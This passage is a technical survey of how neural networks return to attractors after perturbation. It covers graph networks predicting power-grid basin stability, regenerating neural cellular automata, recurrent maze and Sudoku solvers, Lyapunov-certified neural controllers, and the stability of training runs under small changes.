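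A neural network can also predict basin stability itself. Nauck, Lindner and colleagues (2021) did this for simulated power grids of 20 and 100 nodes in *Predicting Basin Stability of Power Grids using Graph Neural Networks*. Their graph neural network, which passes information between nodes along the power lines, estimated for each node the probability that the grid returns to synchrony after a random disturbance there. Models trained on the 20-node grids also worked on the 100-node grids without retraining.

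*Toward Dynamic Stability Assessment of Power Grid Topologies using Graph Neural Networks* (Nauck, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 20,000 grids, with 10,000 simulated disturbances per node. These simulations and those of a 1,910-node model based on the Texan grid took about 700,000 processor hours. The trained networks produced their estimates more than a thousand times faster, and those trained on small grids also made accurate predictions for the Texan model. The simulations assume that every node has the same inertia and every line the same strength, so the predictions do not apply to the real Texan grid.

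A disturbance at a node with high basin stability can still do harm. Nauck and colleagues found nodes at which the grid's frequency swings grew to at least six times the size of the initial disturbance. During such a swing, a real grid might switch off machines before the grid could recover. The team therefore also trained neural networks to identify these nodes.

None of these predictions guarantees that the system will return from a particular starting state. *Learn Locally, Extend Globally* (2026) obtains such a guarantee for a model of one generator connected to a large grid. The method, which doesn't use a neural network, learns a function from data near the fixed point and then uses the system's equations to check that the function decreases along trajectories. The certified region covers up to two thirds of the true basin.

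## Cellular automata and puzzle solvers trained to recover from damage

In most of the cases so far, training rewarded a network for fitting its data, and any ability to recover was a by-product. Training can also make recovery a goal by starting some training runs from damaged or half-finished states and using a loss that measures how close the network then gets to the right result.

### Growing a picture from one cell

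A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that repeatedly update their states. Every cell follows the same rule, which sets its next state based on its current state and those of its neighbours. In a neural cellular automaton, the rule is a small neural network. Mordvintsev and colleagues trained such rules to grow a picture, such as a lizard emoji, from a single cell in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata: Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis* (2020).

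Each cell's state is 16 numbers. Three give its colour, and a fourth, alpha, marks whether it belongs to the picture. A cell with alpha above 0.1 is mature. Mature cells and their neighbours count as living. All other cells are empty, and their numbers are reset to zero at every step. The other 12 numbers in each cell's state have no fixed meaning, so training can turn them into signals between cells. On a 64-by-64 grid, the full state has 65,536 numbers.

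At each step, the rule takes a cell's 16 numbers and estimates how steeply each one changes horizontally and vertically across the 3-by-3 neighbourhood. The 16 numbers and 32 estimates enter a network with 128 hidden units and about 8,000 weights, which outputs 16 amounts to add to the cell's state. Each cell skips a step with probability one half, so the cells do not all update together. The same starting grid can therefore develop differently from run to run, so it belongs to a basin only with some probability.

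In the first training regime, every run started from the seed cell, and the loss compared the picture with the target after a random number of steps. When Mordvintsev and colleagues ran the trained rules for longer, some pictures died out, some never stopped growing, and a few were almost stable.

An example with one variable shows why. Suppose x starts at 0 and has to reach 1 in ten steps. The rule x ← x + 0.1 reaches 1 exactly but then keeps growing. The rule x ← 0.5x + 0.5 reaches only 0.999 but then stays near 1. A loss computed only at the tenth step is lower for the first rule.

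The second regime reuses earlier results. Mordvintsev and colleagues kept a pool of 1,024 grids, all seeds at first. Each training step drew 32 grids, replaced the worst one with a fresh seed, ran the rule, computed the loss, and put the results back in the pool. A grid went through 32 runs on average before a seed replaced it. In the one-variable example, the rule x ← x + 0.1 now sometimes starts from its own earlier result, 1, and ends at 2, so its loss is large. The other rule moves even closer to 1. The loss is therefore lower for rules that have the target as an attractor. One very long run would have a similar effect, but training would have to keep all its intermediate activity in memory.

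Early in training, the pool also contains malformed pictures, so the rule learns to correct its own mistakes. But it gets no practice repairing damage that it never causes. For example, a one-variable rule could add 0.1 until x reaches 1 and leave every value from 1 upwards unchanged. This rule would pass both regimes, but if something pushed x to 1.3, x would stay there.

Mordvintsev and colleagues tested three models from the second regime by letting each grow for 100 steps and then removing different halves of the picture or a square from its centre. The models reacted differently, although they had the same training settings. The lizard regrew well without being trained to. But nothing in this regime prevents a damaged picture from growing without limit, failing to respond, or destroying itself.

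The third regime adds damage to the pool. Before each training step, Mordvintsev and colleagues erased a randomly placed circle from the three best pictures in the batch, with the stated aim of enlarging the target's basin. The resulting models were much more robust, even to rectangular cuts that training had not included. However, the evidence consists of animations, with no recovery rates. The models also cannot recover from complete erasure, however they are trained, because a cell can only come to life next to a mature one. The target's basin therefore never covers the whole state space.

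### Measuring regrowth

*Growing 3D Artefacts and Functional Machines with Neural Cellular Automata* (2021) measures how much training for regeneration helps automata regrow a damaged machine, in this case a caterpillar built out of blocks. After a cut through the middle, the caterpillar regrew 99 percent of its blocks if training had included regeneration and 30 percent if it had not. These figures come from one machine and one kind of cut.

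A 2026 review, *A New Kind of Network?* (2026), uses a common scale:

recovery = 100 × (m_final − m_d) / (m_pre − m_d),

where m is the average score on the task before the damage, directly after it (m_d), and at a fixed later time. If the score is 0.9 before the damage, 0.5 after it and 0.8 at the end, recovery is 75 percent. This differs from basin stability because the formula uses averages. A result of 75 percent could mean that three runs in four recover completely and the fourth not at all, or that every run stops three quarters of the way back. Basin stability would be 0.75 in the first case and 0 in the second.

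Damage also matters more if it comes often. In *Towards self-organized control* (2021), a cellular automaton balances a pole on a moving cart. It kept the pole up for several hundred steps even when its grid was damaged about once every two steps of the cart. Its average score fell further when the damage was spread uniformly over the grid, a pattern it had not been trained on. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) found that damage at one spot affects cells far away, and that recovery depends on small fluctuations across most of the pattern. A second wound elsewhere could therefore interfere with the repair of the first.

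### Giving the network the puzzle at every step

The automaton always returns to the same picture, but a maze solver must reach a different end state for each maze. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) trained networks that apply one block of layers repeatedly, so a user can run them longer on harder puzzles. They trained the networks on 9-by-9-pixel mazes with at most 30 iterations. Earlier networks of this type could solve somewhat larger mazes, but their accuracy collapsed if they ran too long, which Bansal and colleagues call overthinking.

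The first remedy, recall, feeds the original puzzle x into every iteration. Without recall, the rule is φ ← r(φ), where φ is the internal state, and the puzzle enters only through the starting state. Damaging the state therefore also damages the only copy of the puzzle. With recall, the rule is φ ← r(φ, x), so each puzzle has its own attractors.

The second remedy, the progressive loss, works much like the pool of earlier pictures. The network runs for a random number of iterations, n, and training treats the result as a new starting state. It then runs for k more iterations, with n + k at most 30, and training computes the loss at the end. Gradients pass only through the last k iterations. This trains the network to improve any partial solution it produces, and it discourages behaviour that depends on how many iterations have passed. The full loss is

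L = (1 − α)L_full + αL_progressive,

where L_full comes from an ordinary run of 30 iterations. For mazes, the best α was only 0.01. On 59-by-59 mazes, networks with both remedies solved 97 percent, those with recall alone 83 percent, and those without recall none.

Bansal and colleagues then changed the networks' internal state while the networks solved 13-by-13 mazes. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 after the first iteration, replaced the whole state with zeros, or replaced it after 50 iterations with the state from a different maze. The table gives the highest accuracy reached and, in brackets, the average number of iterations to a solution.

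| Network | No damage | Noise | Zeros | State from another maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 87% (28) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progressive loss only | 95% (17) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recall only | 100% (24) | 100% (36) | 96% (35) | 97% (34) |
| Both | 100% (22) | 100% (25) | 100% (22) | 100% (29) |

The zeros in the last two columns were almost inevitable, because a network without recall has no information about the maze once its state is gone, and no training could change that. Noise is the fairer comparison, since the noisy state might still have contained some information about the maze.

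The third row is more surprising, because these networks recovered at least 96 percent of the time although their training never started from a partial or damaged state. Most of the recovery therefore seems to come from supplying the puzzle again at each step. The progressive loss removed the remaining failures and made recovery faster. (The paper is inconsistent about when the zeros went in. One passage gives iteration 50, another the first iteration.)

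Recall protects the network from damage to its state but not from damage to the puzzle. Another task was to compute, for each position in a string of bits, whether the number of ones so far is odd. When Bansal and colleagues flipped one input bit after the network had finished, it moved to the answer for the new string. It moved faster when the bit came later, since fewer outputs depend on later bits. This is the right response if the flip corrects the puzzle, but if the flip is an error, the network replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, and its own dynamics do not restore the correct one.

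### Path independence

In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) call a network path independent if, for a given input, it reaches the same long-run behaviour from every starting state. The map x ← (x + 1)/2 is path independent because repeating it leads to 1 from every start, while x ← x + 1 is not, because its result depends on the start and the number of steps. In a path-independent network, each input has a single attractor, whose basin stability is 1 for any choice of the region Q.

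Testing every start is impossible, so they use a score based on swapped states. They run the network on a problem from its usual start, then run it again on the same problem from the state it reached at the end of a different problem. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two resulting internal states, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The intervention is nearly the same as the swap in Bansal and colleagues' last column, but the score compares internal states instead of answers.

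Anil and colleagues also searched for the worst possible starting states, using an optimiser that adjusts them to drive the end states apart. They did not limit how far a starting state could change.

| Task and network | Swap score | Accuracy | Accuracy from the worst starts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-by-13 mazes, path dependent | 0.32 | 87% | 0% |
| 13-by-13 mazes, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
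| 64-bit strings, path dependent | 0.62 | 67% | 0% |
| 64-bit strings, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 100% |

This test is harder than random sampling, but passing it does not prove that there is a single attractor. The optimiser relies on how the end state changes with the starting state, and that change is almost zero inside a strongly attracting basin, so the search could stall even if a second basin existed further away. The comparison is also uneven, because the path-independent networks ran for up to 500 iterations and the others for only 11 or 12, the numbers at which they were most accurate.

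Across many networks, higher swap scores correlated with higher accuracy on harder problems when the networks ran for long enough. Harder problems need more iterations than training used. Extra iterations bring a path-independent network closer to the same end state, but they can take a path-dependent network into states that training didn't prepare it for.

To test whether path independence causes the improvement, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 networks on the bit-string task. Starting half of each batch from random noise, or varying the number of iterations, raised both the path independence score and the accuracy. Penalizing networks for reaching the same end state from different starts lowered both. This is better evidence than a correlation, although random starts might also improve accuracy in other ways, as varied training data does.

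On the same task, runs of a single problem from different starts also usually reached more similar end states when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. A user could therefore check an answer without knowing the solution by running the network again from another start and comparing the results. The check fails if every start leads to the same wrong answer.

### Settling on a wrong answer

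The maze tests so far all used mazes without loops that start at a dead end, as in training. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested one network from each of the two studies, changing the mazes instead of the internal state. When the start could have several neighbouring passages, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 percent for Bansal and colleagues' network and from 100 to 94 percent for Anil and colleagues' network.

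Loops did more harm, and accuracy fell quickly as Knutson and colleagues added them. Running Bansal and colleagues' network beyond 30 iterations did not change its output. Dead-end filling is a simple method that solves a maze by filling in dead ends until only the route remains. It fails on mazes with loops because a loop has no dead end to fill. Across 143,000 mazes, the network's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8 percent of the time, including its mistakes. The network had settled on those wrong answers as firmly as on right ones, so recovery from a damaged state would only have restored the mistake.

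Adding even a small share of loops to the training mazes greatly improved accuracy on mazes with loops, but the retrained networks did worse on mazes larger than those in training.

Knutson and colleagues also found that, on most mazes, Bansal and colleagues' network ended up alternating between two states that both gave the correct route. Bansal and colleagues had concluded that it approaches a fixed point. Anil and colleagues' network always reached a fixed point but was less accurate on large mazes. On mazes where the more accurate network alternates, a program that waits for the state to stop changing would never stop it. In *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026) address such cases by averaging the output over the states that a network visits in the long run, so that the answer no longer depends on when the run stops.

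Recent Sudoku solvers can move away from a correct answer after reaching it, or settle into an attractor at a wrong one. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recurrent network from 2025, solves 55 percent of a set of very hard Sudokus. Its training method assumes that the internal state stops changing once the answer is right. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that this assumption holds for hard puzzles like those in training. On puzzles missing only a row or a single cell, the network stayed stable only about 75 percent of the time, and it sometimes found the correct answer and then moved away from it.

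Ren and Liu attribute the failures on easy puzzles to training data that contained only very hard puzzles, so the network had little practice at holding a nearly finished solution. They added an easier copy of each training puzzle with some of the missing numbers filled in. This eliminated the failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles to 59.9 percent.

The network still failed on many hard puzzles, sometimes because its state settled at a fixed point that gives a wrong grid. Ren and Liu interpret these points as grids with few rule violations, where any small change would create more. In other failures, the state never settled. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compares 93 solved Sudokus with 107 failed ones and also contrasts states that converge with states that wander. Ren and Liu raised accuracy to 96.9 percent by giving the network more attempts at each puzzle,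 with random changes to the input and variation from training.

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, train directly for wider basins. They start training runs from random states, as Anil and colleagues did, and add noise during them. Their network solved 99.8 percent of the hard Sudokus and 93 percent of a set of mazes, compared with 84.8 and 44.9 percent for an earlier solver, the Tiny Recursive Model. Their network's scores also depend on running it from several random starts and choosing the result whose state changes least.

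How much restarts help depends on the basins. To map these, Huang and colleagues ran 512 random starts on each of 256 Sudokus. Some puzzles had one correct attractor with a broad basin. Others had a correct attractor with a narrow basin or with wrong attractors beside it, and some had no correct attractor, so restarts could not solve them. If a tenth of random starts fall in the correct basin, ten restarts have a 65 percent chance of reaching it at least once, and fifty have a 99.5 percent chance.

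A solver that reaches the right basin must still identify the right answer. Huang and colleagues found that states that change less usually give more accurate answers. But states can change just as little at a wrong attractor as at a correct one, and then this criterion cannot distinguish them. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) instead trains the network so that correct solutions attract nearby states.

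Another approach is to build path independence into the network. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) proves that if each step mixes in the input strongly enough, the network has exactly one fixed point and reaches it from every permitted start. In a puzzle solver, that fixed point can still be a wrong answer, and every restart will then lead back to it. There are also proofs that physical systems with neural controllers return to a stable state after a disturbance.

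## Neural controllers with a proven region of return

The recovery rates in the previous section come from tests, which cannot rule out failures from untested starting states. For some machines controlled by neural networks, researchers have proved that the machine returns to its intended state, such as hovering in place, from every state in a stated region. The network takes in the machine's current state, such as a drone's position, tilt and speeds, and outputs motor commands. Its weights are frozen, so the network and machine together form a dynamical system. The intended state has to be an attractor of that system.

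### Lyapunov functions

The proofs use a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V to every state. V is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory that has not yet reached the goal. The energy function of a Hopfield network works in much the same way.

Take the system x′ = −x + x³, where x′ is the rate of change of x and the goal is x = 0. With V = x², the chain rule gives

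dV/dt = 2x · x′ = −2x²(1 − x²).

This is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except 0, which proves without simulation that x approaches 0 from any start in that range. From a start at 1.1, x grows without limit.

With more variables, the argument uses a sublevel set, the set of states where V is below some level c. Suppose V falls everywhere in a bounded sublevel set except at the goal. A trajectory that starts inside can't leave, because V would have to rise to c on the way out. V can stop falling only at the goal, so the whole sublevel set lies inside the basin. Control engineers call the basin the region of attraction, and a sublevel set with such a proof is a certified region.

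Showing that V falls throughout a box around the goal doesn't prove that every state in the box returns to the goal, because a state can leave the box while V falls. Suppose V is x² + 10y² on the square where x and y both run from −1 to 1. A move from (0.9, 0.9) to (1.5, 0.5) lowers V from 8.91 to 4.75 but leaves the square, and nobody has checked what V does outside it. The lowest value of V on the edge of the square is 1, so return is proven only from inside the ellipse where V is below 1, which covers about a quarter of the square.

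### Training a controller together with its proof

For a complicated machine, nobody knows a suitable V in advance. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) trained one network as the controller and a second as V. They subtracted each network's output at the goal from its output everywhere else, so that V is exactly zero at the goal and the controller outputs exactly the command that holds the machine there.

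Training alternates with a search for counterexamples, which are states where V is not positive or does not decrease. Gradient descent adjusts both networks to remove the violations found so far, and the search starts again. The method ends when the search proves that no violation is left in the chosen box. Dai and colleagues could prove this because all their networks were piecewise linear. Each unit is either on or off, so a mixed-integer solver, a type of optimisation program, can find the worst violation over all combinations of on and off units.

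This search is slow, even for very small networks. Training and checking a pendulum controller with two hidden layers of two units each took up to three hours. It took a day for a drone confined to a vertical plane, which has six state variables, and three days for a drone in three dimensions, which has twelve. On the largest system, training the networks directly to reduce the worst violation worked, but adding counterexamples to a training set did not work within five days, apparently because the networks fitted those counterexamples and developed violations at other states.

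Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, made two changes. During training they looked for counterexamples with a cheap gradient search, which can miss some, and ran the rigorous check only once at the end. They also relaxed the condition. For every state x in the box, with next state x⁺, they require that

V(x) ≥ ρ, or V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is still in the box.

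V no longer has to fall at states where it is at or above the level ρ. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, even at states from which the machine can't return. Under that requirement, the gradient search always found violations for the six-variable drone.

The certified region can now also extend to the edges of the box. In an example by Yang and colleagues, each step multiplies a two-variable state by 0.9, and V is the squared distance from the goal. The older method certifies the largest circle that fits in the square box, which covers 79 percent of the box's area, while the new one certifies the whole square. In six dimensions, the corresponding ball would fill 8 percent of its box.

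The constant κ also gives an upper bound on how long the return takes, which basin stability does not. If κ is 0.1, V falls to a tenth of its starting value within 22 steps.

A controller could satisfy the condition trivially, with a region so small that it contains almost no states. Yang and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that favors regions that include chosen states further out.

### Checking every state in a box

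The final check has to cover infinitely many states. Yang and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a function over a box of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to be conclusive, it splits the box and computes bounds for each smaller box.

The one-variable system shows how splitting helps. V falls at the rate 2x² − 2x⁴, which we must prove is positive for x from 0.5 to 0.9. Over that range 2x² is at least 0.5 and 2x⁴ is at most 1.31, so the difference is at least −0.81. This bound is negative, so it doesn't prove the claim. Splitting the range into 0.5 to 0.7, 0.7 to 0.8, 0.8 to 0.85 and 0.85 to 0.9 and repeating the calculation gives lower bounds of 0.02, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.13. All four are positive, which completes the proof. As Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, the real program bounds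 each operation with sloping lines instead of constants, which gives tighter bounds. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

Splitting never finishes at the goal. In the example, the bound on the interval from 0 to h is −2h⁴, which is negative however small h is. For this reason, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, leave out a small neighbourhood of the goal, so they do not prove that the system converges to the goal exactly. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, cover this neighbourhood with a separate analysis. In the example, the eigenvalue test would be enough, because the slope of the system at 0 is −1.

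### How large the regions are

In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) compute the guaranteed bounds during training as well and adjust the networks so that those bounds pass verification. They split difficult boxes during training and use the final list of boxes for verification. The table compares their results with those of Yang and colleagues. The volumes mix units such as metres and radians, so they are comparable only within a row. The times exclude training.

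| System | Variables | Yang and colleagues: volume | Time | Shi and colleagues: volume | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 239 | 33 s | 505 | 1.8 s |
| Vehicle following a path, large steering limit | 2 | 18.3 | 39 s | 20.8 | 3.0 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 3.29 | 1.1 h | 54.4 | 49 s |
| The same drone, with a distance sensor only | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.9 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.8 h |

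In the last row, the controller receives only distances to the ground along six rays and must estimate the drone's state. The estimate can be wrong, so the proof covers four state variables and four estimation errors. Yang and colleagues describe their result as the first formal guarantee of this kind for a neural controller that cannot observe the full state.

For the pendulum, the certified region grew from 41 to 88 percent of the search box. For the eight-dimensional system in the last row, it grew 164-fold, which makes it about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. It still fills only about 0.1 percent of the box.

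Part of the remaining gap comes from the choice of V. A theorem by Zubov describes a function W that rises from 0 at the goal to exactly 1 at the edge of the basin, so its sublevel sets can fill the whole basin. It has to satisfy

∇W(x) · f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where f gives the rate of change of the state and Ψ is some function that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. In the one-variable example, V = x² satisfies this with Ψ = 2x², which is why the certified range from −1 to 1 is the entire basin.

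Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, train V to approximate such a function. They report regions 5 to 150,000 times as large as those of earlier methods. The factor of 150,000 is for the six-variable drone, where a gradient search found no violations but the full region has no formal proof.

### A certified region and a sampled basin

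Dai and colleagues also simulated the six-variable drone from 10,000 random states. It reached the goal from 9,996 of them, so the sampling estimator gives a basin stability of 0.9996. A standard linear controller failed from 1,922 of the same states, often because it required more thrust than the motors could produce. The random states came from a box with about twice the volume of the one Dai and colleagues had checked, so the four failures do not contradict the proof.

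The average does not show which starts fail, but with a certified region an operator can compute V for the drone's current state, and return is guaranteed if V is below ρ. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the disturbance, provided the drone is still inside the region afterward. The distance from the goal to the edge of the region is therefore a guaranteed lower bound on the margin.

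Li and colleagues show how much weaker sampling can be than proof. After only the first stage of their training, controllers for the six-variable drone and for a pole on a cart passed the simulation test in every training run, yet in every run a gradient search found states where V failed to fall. For a drone with twelve variables, more than a million simulated flights all converged, which implies with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about three starts in a million fail. Longer searches still often found violations. A violation invalidates the proof, but the drone may still return, since V can rise briefly on the way to the goal.

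A certified region can also be much smaller than the basin. Yang and colleagues report that their drone with the distance sensor reached its cruising height from most states in the search box, yet the certified region in the table fills less than a thousandth of a percent of that box. A small certified region may therefore be due more to the limits of the proof method than to a fragile controller.

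### What the proof takes for granted

Yang and colleagues assume that they know the equations of motion exactly, as do Shi and colleagues. Dai and colleagues proved their result for a neural network that approximates those equations. The approximation was rough for the twelve-variable drone. When they simulated the drone with the original equations, V sometimes rose, but the drone still reached the goal.

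A proof can cover model errors and outside forces if they are small enough. Adding an unknown push e to the earlier example gives x′ = −x + x³ + e. V still falls wherever |e| is smaller than |x| − |x|³. If |e| never exceeds 0.2, V falls whenever |x| is between about 0.21 and 0.88, so every start within 0.88 of the goal ends up within 0.21 of it and stays there. A constant push above 0.385 drives the system away even from a start at the goal. The proof for the controllers of Yang and colleagues covers uncertainty only in the starting state, so it does not allow for model errors or outside forces such as a steady wind.

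Several groups have weakened these assumptions. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* describes earlier work, from 2022, that learned unknown equations with a network and bounded the effect of the network's error, so that the guarantee also held for the true system. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) stabilises a magnetically levitated iron ball in this setting, and again the actual region of return is larger than the certified one. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains the controller and V over a range of system parameters and looks for a region valid for all of them. In the one-variable example, if the coefficient of x³ can lie between 0.5 and 1.5, the region shrinks from |x| < 1 to |x| < 0.82. For systems with random disturbances, *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) replaces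 guaranteed return with a probability of return.

The number of variables remains the main obstacle to verification. Dividing each of eight variables into ten parts gives a hundred million boxes, and dividing twelve gives a trillion. Shi and colleagues' verifier examined 2.7 billion boxes for the drone with the distance sensor, and they name the restriction to low-dimensional systems as a limitation of their own and earlier work. By comparison, the autoencoders that recover their training images have 12,288 state variables.

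When a full proof is infeasible, a weaker one may still be possible. For the six-variable drone, Li and colleagues verified only a thin band around a sublevel set, and the verification took 58 hours. The result proves that the drone never leaves the set, but not that it reaches the goal.

A proof also depends on the program that checks it. Yang and colleagues found a mistake in the code of a 2023 study of a six-variable aircraft model. The program skipped every state where at least one of the six variables was close to the goal, when it should have skipped only states where all six were. This left almost half of the box's volume unchecked. After the correction, training no longer succeeded.

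V can come from any method, as long as the check is sound. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models write the certificates, and a solver or the proof assistant Lean checks them. One of its test systems is a pendulum whose original proof left out a disc of radius 0.4 around the goal.

### Why the goal needs a formula

Every part of the method uses the goal as a list of numbers, such as an angle and a speed for an upright pendulum. V must be zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, the controller's output must hold the machine there, and the counterexample search compares V before and after each step.

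A mistake in the goal invalidates the result or makes it useless. Li and colleagues point out that two earlier methods did not ensure that the controller holds the system at the goal, so the goal was not a fixed point and the claimed guarantee of convergence was unsound. If an engineer enters the wrong hovering height for a drone, the proof can still be correct, but the drone will return to the wrong height.

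A goal can also be a set of states instead of a single point, but the verifier needs a formula that defines which states belong to the set. Engineers can write one for "upright" or "hovering at one metre". There is no agreed formula for whether a language model's answer is honest or helpful, so those goals cannot be verified this way.

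## Which solution a training run reaches after a small change

The weights of the controllers above are fixed while the machine moves. During training, the weights are the state that evolves, and a small change to them may or may not affect which solution the remaining updates reach.

A network with one weight shows how much the timing of a small change can matter. The network multiplies its input x by the same weight w twice, so it outputs w²x, and it is trained to output x. With the loss (w² − 1)²/4, each step of gradient descent adds η(w − w³) to the weight, where η is the learning rate, or step size. This system has attractors at −1 and 1. With η = 0.1, a weight that starts at 0.01 rises to about 0.4 in 40 steps and then approaches 1. A push of −0.02 at the start sends it to −1 instead. If the same push comes after 40 steps, the weight still approaches 1, because only a push beyond about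 −0.4 would carry it past 0.

The loss on the straight line between the two solutions peaks at w = 0, where it is 0.25, so the loss barrier is 0.25. Both networks compute the same function, since the square of −1 is 1. A barrier between two trained networks is evidence that they lie in different low-loss regions, but it doesn't show that they behave differently.

### Copying a network partway through training

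Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for the point in training at which the outcome is settled. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both copies to the end. Each copy received the training images in a different random order and with different random distortions. Researchers call this randomness noise, and it was the only thing that could make the finished networks differ. The barrier between them is

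B = max E((1 − s)W₁ + sW₂) − [E(W₁) + E(W₂)]/2,

where W₁ and W₂ are the finished sets of weights, E is the share of images that a network misclassifies, and s runs from 0 to 1 along the line. Frankle and colleagues evaluated 30 evenly spaced points on each line.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the finished networks misclassify 8 and 10 percent of images, an average of 9 percent. If the error peaks at 35 percent on the line between them, the barrier is 35 − 9 = 26 percentage points. If it peaks at 10 percent, the barrier is 1 point. A network counts as stable from step k if the average barrier is below 2 points.

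| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Step 0 | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (large photographs) | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

Copies made at step 0 start with identical weights, but the error between the finished copies rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet. With ten classes, that is 90 percent, compared with about 8 percent for a finished ResNet-20.

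The steps in the table depend on the threshold and on the choice of images. LeNet misclassifies only 1.7 percent of test images, so a rise of 2 points would more than double its error and still count as stable, though its actual rise was less than 1 point. The table is based on test images; on training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable within the range Frankle and colleagues examined.

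Copies made later also have less time to move apart, which could lower the barrier by itself. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, training every copy for the full number of steps and restarting the learning-rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original test.

Frankle and colleagues pruned most of a trained network's weights, reset the rest to their values from an earlier training step, and retrained. The sparsest of these networks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable to noise.

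### The sensitive period

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) used the same copying method on several image classifiers. They concluded that the final low-loss region is fixed within two to three epochs, although one passage gives two to five. ResNet-20 needed 2,000 steps in the earlier study, which is about five epochs, so the two studies roughly agree.

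Fort and colleagues tracked the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much an update based on one image also changes the output for other images. The kernel changed rapidly while the barrier was falling and slowly afterwards. The researchers also replaced the network with its linear approximation at various points in training and trained that instead. Replacing it after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of replacing it at the start, and after 15 to 45 percent of training the approximation did about as well as the full network. A model that is linear in its weights has no separate low-loss regions under the usual losses, which may be why noise matters less once the approximation is good.

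Noise perturbs a network at every step until training ends, so these experiments cannot isolate the effect of a single change. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the noise. They trained two copies of a network on the same images in the same order and changed one copy once, at a chosen moment. Both copies followed the same deterministic training rule, so any difference at the end came from that change.

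At the start of training, changing a single weight of a ResNet-20 was enough to produce a barrier. Changing many weights by a total of 0.01 percent of the size of the initial weights was also enough. The same changes had much less effect after only 0.5 percent of training. Halfway through training, only changes of about 10 percent of the size of the initial weights still produced a barrier.

Kwok and colleagues tried two kinds of change, an extra step along the gradient and a random push. At the start of training, both led to large barriers. Later in training, the network withstood random pushes better than gradient steps of the same size, so tests that use only random pushes can understate how sensitive a partly trained network is.

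When a small change late in training leaves no loss barrier between the copies, they end in the same low-loss region but with different weights and behaviour, so this is only partly a case of return. Fort and colleagues found that networks in one region still disagreed on a noticeable share of test images, although on fewer than networks in different regions did. Kwok and colleagues also found differences in the internal activity of networks with no barrier between them.

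### What makes training more or less sensitive

The architecture and the training method can matter more than the number of layers. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of networks on handwritten digits from the same initial weights. Eight-layer networks without nonlinearities had a barrier of 0.06 percentage points under gradient descent but 74 points under Adam. With four-layer networks, lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.005 to 0.001 cut the barrier from 48 points to 0.07.

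They then started from a network with one nonlinear hidden layer, which had almost no barrier, and changed one part at a time. Connecting each unit to only a small patch of the image left the barrier low. Making all patches share the same weights, as convolutional networks do, raised it, and so did harder datasets. Warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first epochs, lowered Adam's barrier from 2.9 points to 0.2. Since warm-up affects only the start of training, this also suggests that the outcome is settled early.

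Kwok and colleagues obtained similar results for warm-up and Adam on ResNets. Larger batches of images per step and wider, shallower networks also made training less sensitive, while weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, made it more sensitive. Altıntaş and colleagues had found that batch size and weight decay made little difference, but in simpler networks. Even wide networks with a long warm-up had barriers when Kwok and colleagues perturbed them at the very start of training.

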